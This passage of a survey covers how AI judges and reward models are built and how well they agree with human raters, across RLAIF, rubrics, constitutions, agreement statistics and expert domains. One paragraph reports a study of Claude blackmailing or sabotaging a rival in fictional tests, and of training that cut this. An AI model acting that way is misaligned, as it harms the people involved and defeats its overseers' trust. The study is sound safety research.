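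Higher agreement still seems to help the policy. The researchers compared two prompts for the large judge, one with 76.1 percent agreement and the other with 78.0 percent. Raters preferred the second prompt's policy 59 percent of the time, or 55 percent after the correction for length. But the reward model trained on the second prompt's labels was worse at predicting human choices, with 74.2 percent accuracy compared with 77.9 percent for the other. With only two policies this could be chance, but it's a reason to judge labels by the policy they produce as well as by their agreement score.

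Noise in the human labels, perhaps along with systematic errors that nobody has identified, is a more likely cause of the gap between 88 and 76 percent in harmlessness than the original raters' taste for canned refusals. Bai and colleagues found that systematic error in Anthropic's human labels, and Lee and colleagues trained their RLHF policy on the public release of that data. A judge that didn't share this taste would disagree with the original raters and could still be right. But the taste can't easily explain the gap, because the final raters only marked each answer as harmful or harmless, and a canned refusal is harmless. Lee and colleagues didn't test these explanations. A careful panel could do so by relabeling the pairs on which the judge and the human raters disagreed.

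### Is the reinforcement learning needed?

A strong model that can judge answers can also write them, so developers could skip the verdicts and train the policy to imitate the strong model's answers through supervised fine-tuning. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue that many reported gains from RLAIF came from not comparing it with this alternative.

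At the time, a typical open-source project first trained its model to imitate GPT-3.5's answers, then improved it using GPT-4's preferences. The model got better, but GPT-4 also wrote much better answers than GPT-3.5. Sharma and colleagues compared two ways of training several base models, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, on the same set of user requests. In the first, RLAIF, the model imitated GPT-3.5 on 10 percent of the requests and learned from GPT-4's preferences on the rest. In the second, it imitated GPT-4's answers to all the requests.

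RLAIF often beat training on GPT-3.5's answers by more than 10 percentage points. But training on GPT-4's answers matched or beat RLAIF for every base model, and the pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4. When the same strong model supplied both the training answers and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing.

The test should have favored RLAIF, because the model that supplied the preferences also graded the final answers, with the same prompt. No people judged the results, so the study shows only which method scores higher when GPT-4 or Claude is the grader. Human raters might have ranked the methods differently.

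Sharma and colleagues suggest that preferences can only teach a policy to choose among answers that appear in the training pairs. They simulated a choice among 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's typical answer was better than about 80 percent of them and the student's better than about 40 percent. Learning from perfectly accurate preferences between the student's own answers improved the student, but imitating the teacher improved it more, because the student's pairs rarely contained an answer as good as the teacher's. This explanation fits some of their experiments better than others, because their real training pairs included one answer by the teacher.

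The algorithm may matter too. Sharma and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on a fixed set of labeled pairs without a separate reward model. In Lee and colleagues' experiments the policy kept writing new answers during training, so it could gradually reach better ones. Lee and colleagues never tested imitation of PaLM 2 L's own answers, so the objection applies to their main results. It applies less to one of their direct RLAIF runs on helpful conversation, where the judge and the starting policy were the same model. Raters preferred the trained version 66 percent of the time, and this gain can't have come from a stronger teacher. (What happens when a model trains on its own verdicts for longer is a separate problem.)

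Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that AI feedback is most useful where the policy can already produce some very good answers and the judge can pick them out. They warn against applying this result to RLHF, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write them, so human preferences can favor better answers than human writers supply. For a language model, comparing two long answers may take more compute than writing one.

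### Rubrics as rewards

Reinforcement learning works especially well when a program can check the answer, as it can for a math problem with a known solution. According to Lambert, interest in rubrics grew in late 2024 and 2025, as developers looked for a similar reward for requests that no program can check.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. One model reads the user's request and writes a list of weighted criteria. A judge then reads the request, the policy's answer and a single criterion, and replies "yes", "part" or "no". The weighted replies add up to the reward. Suppose three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the judge replies "yes", "part" and "no" respectively. If "part" earns half credit, the answer scores 6.5 out of 10.

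The prompt for the rubric writer also asks for criteria that distinguish between broadly acceptable answers. Reinforcement learning needs these differences because if every answer to a request gets the same score, the algorithm has no basis for favoring one over another. Partial credit helps for the same reason. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) tested models on requests with many expert-written criteria. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on 40.4 percent of the tasks, and five models did so on fewer than 5 percent. If only perfect answers were rewarded, a weak policy would almost never receive a reward. The paper reports that training on expert rubrics improved both instruction following and work by AI agents, with fairly little data.

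Rubric training can also be cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained on about 320 prompts with expert-checked criteria, and a small Gemini model graded its answers for about $12. On 81 other prompts, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, while the average answer became a third shorter. The researchers used those same 81 prompts to pick the best of ten saved versions of the model, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated. The average training score rose until the third of five passes through the data and then fell.

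A judge that applies a rubric follows a written standard rather than predicting how a human would rate the answer. Human judgment comes in earlier, when an expert decides what belongs in the rubric and how much each item should count. If a model writes the rubric, it makes those decisions, and a mistake in the rubric affects every grade the judge gives.

*Rubricon* (2026) tests whether automatically generated rubrics are suitable for training. The researchers trained copies of a Qwen model on 1,204 health prompts, changing only which automatic generator wrote the rubrics, and then scored the copies on 500 new prompts with rubrics written by experts. The paper reports that the results support training with its own generator, which refines its rubrics in two rounds. The final test uses expert criteria that the models never trained on, so the result doesn't depend on the machine-written criteria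 being right.

### Graders trained for the job

Some developers train a judge, called a generative reward model, to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its training data determines what it learns to match, which isn't always human opinion.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a grader trained to predict the grades of other language models. Several frontier models grade each sample answer against a rubric, and the researchers keep the median grade on each criterion. They reward a smaller model for reproducing those grades in the required format and leave its written reasoning unsupervised. The median removes errors that only one or two of the frontier models make, but if most of them share an error, the smaller model is rewarded for copying it.

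*EnGRICH* (2026) relies more directly on human judgment. Its training data includes labels marking the better answer and critiques in which people explain what is good or bad about an answer. Critiques can reveal when a judge has picked the right answer for a bad reason, which training on labels alone would reward. The researchers use the critiques to train a second model, which assesses the judge's reasoning on a larger set of examples that have only labels. The finished judge works on its own, and is trained both to reach the verdict that people gave and to look for the things they looked for. The process also relies on other models, since Qwen3.7-Max turned points from the human critiques into rubrics.

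A judge can also learn from verified results instead of raters' opinions. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a small model learns to write and apply its own rubrics through training that compares them with verified successes and failures.

### Constitutions and specifications at the laboratories

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its constitution, a list of separate principles, with a new one, a long document that explains the reasons for the behavior it wants. The company says its Claude models use the new constitution to create training data, including example answers and rankings of possible answers. Of these data, the rankings are the most similar to the A-or-B comparisons from 2022. They are meant to follow the constitution rather than predict how a crowdworker would rank the answers.

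In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from taking harmful actions in fictional tests that tempted it to blackmail someone or sabotage a rival's work. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations, using a prompted model judge to remove the bad examples. The rate of harmful actions fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Filtering with scores from the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse. The researchers think this reward model was poor at judging behavior in such situations. Most of the safety training data at the time consisted of ordinary chats, so it would have had little chance to learn.

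Another dataset worked much better. In it, users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas, and Claude rewrites each draft answer using the relevant part of the constitution. After training on these answers, the rate fell to about 1 percent, compared with 19 percent without the rewriting step. This is essentially the 2022 revision stage with a fuller constitution, and it uses Claude's judgment to improve answers rather than to choose between them.

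Other laboratories also combine methods. Lambert reports that OpenAI trained reasoning models such as o1 to refer to its written safety policies, and that NVIDIA has used a mixture of purchased human preferences and model feedback. Any reward model trained on human preferences is still trained to predict raters' judgments, even when the developer uses a written standard elsewhere in training, and raters may reward an answer that the standard forbids. Kutasov and colleagues write that fully aligning a frontier model will still require making rewards consistent with the constitution.

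## How closely model judges agree with human raters

A common defense of model judges is that they agree with people more than 80 percent of the time. The figure comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues released in 2023. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, spread evenly across eight categories such as writing, coding and math. For example, a chatbot writes a travel post about Hawaii, then has to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A.

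Six chatbots, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered the questions. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever its preference changed with the order.

Agreement here means the probability that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85 percent of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. These figures leave out every comparison that either rater called a tie. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66 percent of the time on the opening questions and 66 percent on the follow-up questions, while two people agreed 63 and 67 percent of the time.

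GPT-4 kept pace with people either way, but the famous figure covers only about 64 percent of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. (Lee and colleagues' 78 percent for summaries has a similar limitation.)

Agreement also depends on which chatbots are in the test. GPT-4 and people agreed on roughly 70 percent of the pairs without ties when the two chatbots were about equally good, and on nearly all of them when one was far better. A developer comparing two versions of the same model should probably expect agreement closer to 70 percent.

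Leaving out ties can make weak judges look strong. Zheng and colleagues tested three judges on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with the visitors 87, 83 and 84 percent of the time when ties were left out, and 64, 54 and 53 percent when they were included. The weaker judges changed their verdicts more often when the order of the answers changed. Those verdicts counted as ties, so the first set of figures excluded more of the weaker judges' verdicts.

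### Kappa and the missing ties

Some agreement is luck. If two raters each pick A half the time and B half the time, they will agree on half of the pairs even if they never read the answers. Cohen's kappa subtracts this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the level of agreement the two raters would reach if each kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

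Norman and colleagues provide the broadest recent measurements, with about 541,000 judgments by 21 models on three benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, at 0.511, with raw agreement of 0.849. For all 21 judges, raw agreement exceeded kappa by at least 0.33. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement and conclude that raw agreement badly overstates how good judges are.

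The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 0.5, and raw agreement of 0.849 gives

κ = (0.849 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.70

With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), chance agreement falls to one third and kappa rises to about 0.77. Agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.511 only if chance agreement were about 0.69. That could happen, for example, if both raters favored the same label and each chose it 81 percent of the time, but the paper describes the MT-Bench labels as balanced.

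Raw agreement and kappa seem to cover different pairs. Norman and colleagues state that their raw agreement excludes pairs that people called ties. Kappa compares the judge with all the human labels, which on MT-Bench include ties.

A made-up example shows how this could produce the gap. Suppose people judge 1,000 pairs, prefer A in 400, prefer B in 400 and call the other 200 ties. The judge picks the same winner in 680 of the 800 pairs that have one, which is 85 percent. But it rarely calls ties, and does so in only 20 of the 200 pairs that people called ties. Over all 1,000 pairs, it agrees with people 70 percent of the time. If the judge calls 60 ties in total and splits its other verdicts evenly between A and B, chance agreement is about 39 percent and kappa is 0.51.

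RewardBench, another of the three benchmarks, supports this account. Each of its pairs has a preferred and a rejected answer, so there are no human ties to leave out. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement was 0.956, for which the formula for two balanced labels gives a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.898.

When people preferred one answer on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually chose the same one (0.849). Over all pairs, including those that people considered equal, its score of 0.511 is about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.49 among human experts on a smaller sample of MT-Bench comparisons. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that the best judges agree with MT-Bench's raters about as much as those raters agree with one another.

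Kappa can mislead too, especially when almost every item has the same label. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether each step of legal reasoning appeared in analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They agreed on 97 percent of the checks, but kappa was only 0.14. Nearly every step was present, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 96.5 percent. The sample had too few missing steps to show whether the annotators could spot one. For the same reason, the three model judges' 96 to 98 percent agreement with the annotators' consensus is weak evidence that the judges could spot a missing step.

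### Preference and correctness

MT-Bench does little to separate good judges from bad ones. The kappas of all 21 models lie between 0.376 and 0.511, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, is only 0.06 below the best. JudgeBench separates them much more, with kappas from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its 350 answer pairs cover areas such as mathematics and coding, and the labels mark which answer is objectively correct instead of which one a person liked.

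The table gives the kappas that Norman and colleagues report for seven of the judges, with each judge's rank among the 21 in parentheses.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
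| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 (20) | 0.271 (21) | 0.679 (19) |

Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places in rank between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Some of this movement means little, because the scores of neighboring judges on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 on average, and a few different verdicts could reorder them. Llama 3.3 70B's fall from 5th to 20th is harder to explain this way. On JudgeBench it picked the correct answer 66 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 50 percent for guessing.

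A judge can evidently learn what people like in an answer without being able to tell whether it is right. Someone choosing a judge from MT-Bench alone might pick Llama 3.3 70B over MiniMax M2.7, even though Llama is much worse at judging mathematics.

Norman and colleagues also turned off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning to keep the comparison even. This probably lowered some of the JudgeBench scores, because reasoning helps models check proofs and programs.

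A judge that does badly on JudgeBench can still do very well on an easier task. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) had 54 models score 1,994 answers to factual questions. The models also received the correct answers, so they only had to decide whether each pair matched. Three trained annotators did the same task, scoring each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and their average kappa with one another was 0.801. The highest kappa for a model was 0.813, achieved by Mixtral 8x22B, the same model family and size that came last on JudgeBench.

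Han and colleagues first checked whether each model's scores correlated with the annotators' average. Correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a judge scored every answer 0.3 points lower than people did, the correlation would be perfect, but the judge would almost never give the same score. Nine of the 36 models that passed the correlation check failed a stricter one based on kappa.

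The remaining 27 judges form the study's top tier. The researchers call 23 of them "human-like", because their agreement with the annotators was within the usual range for people, and the other four "super-consistent", because their agreement was above that range. The researchers suggest that these four may find the right score more reliably than any one person, or may ignore subtleties that people reasonably disagree about.

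The evidence for this category is weak, because Mixtral's kappa was only 0.012 above the human average and the researchers estimated the normal human range from just three pairs of annotators. It is safer to conclude that many models, some of them fairly small, can compare an answer with a reference about as well as a trained person. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5-chat reached only 0.720 and missed the top tier.

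### How much the grading scale matters

Judges that score one answer at a time need a scale, and developers often choose one without much thought. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the choice affects agreement with people. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so they could in principle express the same judgment on all three.

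The researchers compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Unlike an ordinary correlation, this version of the ICC falls when one group consistently scores higher than the other. The ICC was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

These figures overstate how well a typical judge agrees with human raters, because averaging six models removes some of their individual errors. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o alone reached 0.816 and Mistral 7B only 0.596. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the scale.

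Agreement depended even more on the task. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC was 0.905 for rating how similar two sentences are and 0.862 for rating toxicity, but 0.582 for summaries and 0.517 for MT-Bench answers. MT-Bench was also an exception to the general result, since its agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale, at 0.570. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so the difference from the 0–5 scale could easily be noise.

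Although the ICC for MT-Bench was low, the models' scores differed from people's by an average of 8.5 percent of the scale, less than the 10.2 percent gap for sentence similarity. The ICC was low partly because the items don't vary much, as with the legal checks that almost always came out "yes". When most answers deserve similar scores, even small errors can change their order and lower the ICC.

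A more practical reason to keep the scale fixed is that a developer who switches from a 5-point to a 100-point scale between two evaluations of open-ended answers can't make the old scores comparable just by multiplying them by 20. On MT-Bench, the same model's scores on the three scales agreed only moderately, with an average ICC of 0.740, even after the researchers converted them to a common range. Agreement was higher on moral questions, with an average ICC of 0.958.

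### When can a judge replace a rater?

These numbers don't establish how much agreement is enough. A kappa of 0.5 might be excellent on a task where people reach 0.5 with each other, but useless where they reach 0.9. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to give a yes-or-no answer about whether a model's agreement is high enough. The test needs at least three human raters and, in most of their experiments, between 50 and 150 items.

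The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well that person and the model judge match the remaining raters. Suppose Ana and Ben prefer answer A, Cleo prefers B and the judge picks A. With Cleo left out, the judge matches both Ana and Ben while Cleo matches neither, so the judge wins. With Ana left out, she and the judge each match Ben but not Cleo, so they tie, and each gets credit for doing at least as well as the other.

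After repeating this for every item, the researchers calculate two shares for each rater. One is the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the rater, and the other is the share on which the rater did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that rater if a statistical test supports

judge's share > rater's share − ε

The margin ε allows for the higher cost of human ratings. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. They test the judge against each rater separately and correct for the multiple tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

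Because of the margin, a pass shows only that the judge isn't much worse than the expert, though that may be all a developer on a budget needs. With enough data, the judge can pass even if it does at least as well as the expert on 70 percent of items and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 80 percent.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of rated summaries, but most passed on simpler tasks such as judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews. Results also varied within a dataset of skin lesion images. Every model tried on it passed for color features, such as a bluish glow, but the models struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry.

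GPT-4o failed on MT-Bench, where the test didn't show that it beat any of the three experts, even though it did at least as well as the left-out expert on 77 percent of the items. A judge can fail because it is bad or because the human labels are too noisy to show that it is good. The MT-Bench dataset had only about two raters per item, so leaving one out usually left a single person to compare against, and people often disagree on MT-Bench. Prompting can also affect whether a judge passes. With four worked examples in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini passed on SummEval.

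The original test requires the same people to rate every item, which is rare in large crowdsourced datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human ratings at random for each item, then forms a mixed panel by replacing one of them with the judge's. It measures agreement in the all-human and mixed panels using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with any number of raters. The judge passes if the test establishes with enough confidence that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10 percent. For example, if the human panels have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40. Disagreement in the mixed panels must then stay below 0.44, which means an alpha above 0.56.

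Human panels reached an agreement of 0.60 on SummEval. Agreement rose to 0.65 when Gemini 3.1 Pro was swapped in and fell to 0.54 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Across 20 datasets, the 18 models passed in 35.3 percent of 201 combinations of judge and dataset when they reasoned before answering. The share rose to 47.3 percent when each judge used the best of up to five prompting methods, though this figure is a little high because the best method was chosen after the results were known. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method.

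Whether judges passed again depended heavily on the task. With the standard prompt, every judge passed on one set of restaurant reviews and none passed on a dataset about persuasion, where adding Gemini 3.1 Pro cut agreement from 0.31 to 0.06. Human agreement was below 0.2 on most of the datasets that compare generated outputs, such as images or speech. Passing on those datasets means little, because in simulations even a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement fell below 0.1. MultiPref, which compares written answers, had a more usable level of human agreement, 0.28, and swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33.

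### Medicine, law and other expert work

A reliable judge would save the most money where human ratings require an expert. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on professional tasks from many occupations, experts spent more than an hour on each comparison. The researchers trained an experimental grader to compare finished work in the same way. *MKA* (2026) breaks professional tasks into separate criteria, and an automated rater decides whether the work meets each one. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses a model to score answers to business cases.

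Two medical studies also report agreement between experts. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compares judges with physicians on five sets of cases, including one from NEJM Healer, a teaching tool for clinical reasoning. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compares several judges with two independent clinicians on 50 items.

| Study | Measure | Judge and expert | Expert and expert |
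|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | same pass/fail verdict | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *GDPval* | same verdict on a comparison | 66% | 71% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | scores within 10 points of each other | 40% | 46.7% |
| *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* | agreement on NEJM Healer cases, best judge | 82% | 77% |
| *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* | kappa, GPT-5.5 and Grok with the stricter clinician | 0.26 and 0.55 | 0.47 |

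In most rows the judge comes close to the experts, but this can hide weaknesses. The *MKA* rater reached 96.4 percent of the human level of agreement, yet it disagreed with an expert on 3.8 percent of the criteria, about 19 times the 0.2 percent on which two experts disagreed. On business cases, the experts themselves were usually more than ten points apart, so a judge that did almost as well as they did still wasn't precise. It was also 6.4 points more lenient than they were on average.

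The 82 percent for NEJM Healer is the best result from one of five tasks. No single base model matched the physicians on all five, and the errors weren't all in the same direction. Of the three proprietary models tested, GPT-5 was the most generous on one set of cases but scored another set 15 points lower than the physicians did, so a hospital couldn't correct its scores by subtracting a constant. The results of the study of missing information are less certain because it had only 50 items. The plausible range for kappa is 0.30 to 0.77 for Grok and 0.04 to 0.45 for GPT-5.5.

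Reviews of the wider medical literature find the same unevenness. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected studies in which kappas between model judges and human experts ranged from 0.24 to 0.88. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.78 when checking original medical concepts, but 0.24 when researchers had altered them. A team that validated the judge only on unaltered concepts would have missed the drop.

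In law, the most favorable result for model judges comes from *LEXam* (2025), a collection of law exams. Three legal experts scored 50 answers from 0 to 10, and their agreement averaged a weighted kappa of 0.49, which penalizes large gaps more than small ones. The researchers then ran the alternative annotator test, which leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the judge or that expert comes closer to the average of the other two. With no margin in the judge's favor, the combined score of several models beat all three experts, coming closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers.

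The European Court of Human Rights study is less encouraging, though it's hard to interpret. When model judges rated how comprehensively each step was done, their scores correlated with the human consensus at only 0.16 to 0.33. But the human annotators barely agreed with each other on this question (their alpha was 0.09), so there was little consensus to match.

Experts in some other studies agreed more closely than those in LEXam. Two lawyers who scored answers to Greek bar exam questions for *GreekBarBench* (2025) reached an alpha of 0.74. Ten physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) agreed 84.1 percent of the time on whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.612. A judge with a kappa of 0.5 would look weak compared with these physicians, even though it would look acceptable compared with the LEXam experts.

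### Why human agreement isn't a ceiling

A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with one another. Suppose three raters split two to one on a pair. Two of them picked at random agree only one time in three, but a judge that sides with the majority matches a randomly chosen rater two times in three. This is because two raters can disagree due to the mistakes and tastes of either one, while a judge that predicts the majority adds none of its own.

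Calderon and colleagues prove a general version of this. For their test, the best possible judge gives the raters' majority verdict when the task has fixed labels and their average when it has numerical scores. Such a judge does at least as well as the left-out rater on every item. Agreement is still limited, because no single verdict can match every rater when they disagree, but the limit is higher than the level of agreement people reach with one another.

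On MT-Bench, two people agree on 81 percent of pairs without ties. If every such pair has a right answer and raters make mistakes independently, each person is right about 89 percent of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with a person about 89 percent of the time. GPT-4 agrees with people 85 percent of the time, which under the same assumptions would make it right about 94 percent of the time, more often than the raters.

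Both assumptions are doubtful. Many MT-Bench questions have no single right answer, and GPT-4 probably makes some of the same mistakes as the human raters. The error in Vicuna's economics answer may be one example. Each shared mistake counts as agreement, so a judge can agree with humans more often than they agree with each other partly by making the mistakes most raters make.

When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's judgment. Raters considered it reasonable 75 percent of the time and were willing to change their own choice 34 percent of the time. Some of the original disagreements were therefore probably mistakes by the raters. But GPT-4's explanations are fluent and confident, and they may have persuaded some raters who had been right.

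In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a group of models matched the main expert panels' scores for diagnosis, reasoning and safety more closely than a second human panel did. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the second panel scored only 30 cases, compared with 300 for the models. Omar and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. In 49 of the 71 cases where a judge passed their test with the standard prompt, swapping the judge into the panel raised agreement within it.

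Researchers usually can't check whether higher agreement means better judgment, because they have only the human labels to compare against. Omar and colleagues could check this on one dataset of small photographs with known correct labels. The human annotators were right 94 percent of the time on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

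This evidence is reassuring for photographs, where people's mistakes are mostly independent, but it is weaker for preferences between long answers, where raters and judges may share a bias toward confident prose.

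## Whether judges reproduce disagreement among people

The best possible judge in Calderon and colleagues' test gives the verdict that most raters would give, so on a question that divides people, its verdict doesn't reflect the minority's view. Suppose 100 raters compare two drafts of a wedding toast, and 60 prefer the funny one while 40 prefer the sincere one. A judge that predicts the majority's choice picks the funny draft every time, while a judge that reproduces the spread picks it about 60 percent of the time, or reports that about 60 percent of people would choose it.

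The usual agreement scores are higher for a judge that always gives the majority answer than for one that reproduces the split among raters. If 60 percent of raters choose A and 40 percent choose B, a judge that always answers A matches a randomly chosen rater 60 percent of the time. A judge that answers A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, at random, matches only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Developers who select judges by agreement therefore tend to pick ones that hide disagreement among raters.

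This does no harm if someone only needs to pick one toast. It matters more in training, because a reward model trained on labels that are always A learns a much stronger preference than the raters have. It also matters if the developer wants to know which questions to send to a human reviewer, because the judge gives the same verdict whether raters split 60–40 or 99–1.

### AlpacaFarm's simulated raters

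*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the most explicit attempt to imitate a whole pool of raters. Its purpose was to let researchers test training methods on simulated labels, at about $6 per 1,000 comparisons, before paying crowdworkers about $300 for the same number. For this to work, a method had to succeed or fail in the simulator as it would with human labels.

Their pool had 13 simulated annotators. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The annotators differed in their prompts, worked examples and output formats, and one had instructions to prefer long answers and another short ones. For training labels, the researchers also flipped 25 percent of the verdicts at random, to imitate the inconsistency of individual people. They did not flip verdicts when using the pool to evaluate finished models.

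Without the flips, the pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65 percent of the time, and another crowdworker agreed with that majority 66 percent of the time. But a single GPT-4 prompt did about as well as the pool, so agreement rates were no reason to prefer 13 annotators to one.

The difference showed up in what the researchers call variance, or how often one verdict departs from the majority of three others from the same source. Variance was 0.35 for people and 0.1 for the single GPT-4 prompt. The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of label and optimized against them. With labels from people or from the noisy pool, further optimization eventually made the answers worse, the overoptimization described earlier. With labels from the single prompt, the answers seemed to keep improving.

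| Source of training labels | Variance | Overoptimization | Human win rate of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | yes | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.1 | no | 50% |
| Simulated pool, no flips | 0.26 | no | not reported |
| Simulated pool, 25% flipped | 0.43 | yes | 43% |

A researcher who relied on the single prompt would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which method works better. In that simulation, generating 1,024 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward looked much better than reinforcement learning. With human labels, reinforcement learning did better, winning 55.1 percent of comparisons with Davinci003's answers, while keeping the best of 1,024 answers won 50.7 percent.

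Dubois and colleagues found that the noisy simulator ranked models in nearly the same order as training and evaluation with human feedback did. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means the same order. The wide range of models made this easier, from an untrained LLaMA model, which won 6.5 percent of human comparisons, to GPT-4, which won 69.8 percent. Without the ready-made models, the correlation was 0.94.

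The simulator ranked two pairs of models in the opposite order from people. People gave the reinforcement learning policy a higher win rate than ChatGPT (55.1 against 52.9 percent), while the simulator put ChatGPT well ahead (61.4 against 46.8 percent). People also rated a model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples above one fine-tuned on 52,000 (44.3 against 40.7 percent), while the simulator rated it lower (36.7 against 39.2 percent). Dubois and colleagues consider neither reversal a major mistake. The human gaps are small, but the simulator's 15-point lead for ChatGPT is harder to dismiss, even though the policy it evaluated was trained on simulated labels.

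The noisy pool simulates people more faithfully but trained a worse model, as the last column of the table shows. Before any preference training, the starting model won 44 percent of human comparisons. Training on the noisy pool's labels left it at 43 percent, while training on the single prompt's labels raised it to 50 percent. Dubois and colleagues accept this trade-off and recommend the noisy pool for comparing methods, because it fails where human labels fail, and a single consistent judge for training a model that people will use.

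Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the human labels were noisy too, and the policy trained on them performed best. The human labels may have contained information about people's preferences that the simulated labels lacked. Crowdworkers from the same pool also judged the results, which probably favored the policy trained on crowdworkers' labels.

### Random noise and real disagreement

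AlpacaFarm's noisy pool is weaker evidence about human disagreement than its success at ranking methods might suggest. When Dubois and colleagues tested its parts separately, the 13 annotators without random flips showed no overoptimization, while a single GPT-4 prompt with random flips did. The effect therefore came mostly from the flips, and the variety of annotators added little. The researchers had also chosen a 25 percent flip rate because it was the lowest they tried that produced overoptimization, so the simulator reproduces the effect partly because they tuned it to. The noisy pool's variance of 0.43 is about as far from the human 0.35 as the 0.26 of the pool without flips.

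Random flips also put the disagreement in the wrong places. Real raters mostly agree on clear cases and divide on ambiguous ones. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random turns a unanimous preference into a 75–25 split, but only changes a 60–40 split to 55–45.

Models' judgments seem to reflect which cases people find ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders who had classified texts for a set of studies. In the studies with more reliable human coding, the models' average agreement with a held-out coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. On the texts that divided people, the models also disagreed more with one another, and most models changed their answers more often when the prompt changed slightly. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled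 each turn of a conversation. A judge giving yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.93 on turns where all five agreed and 0.755 where only a plurality did.

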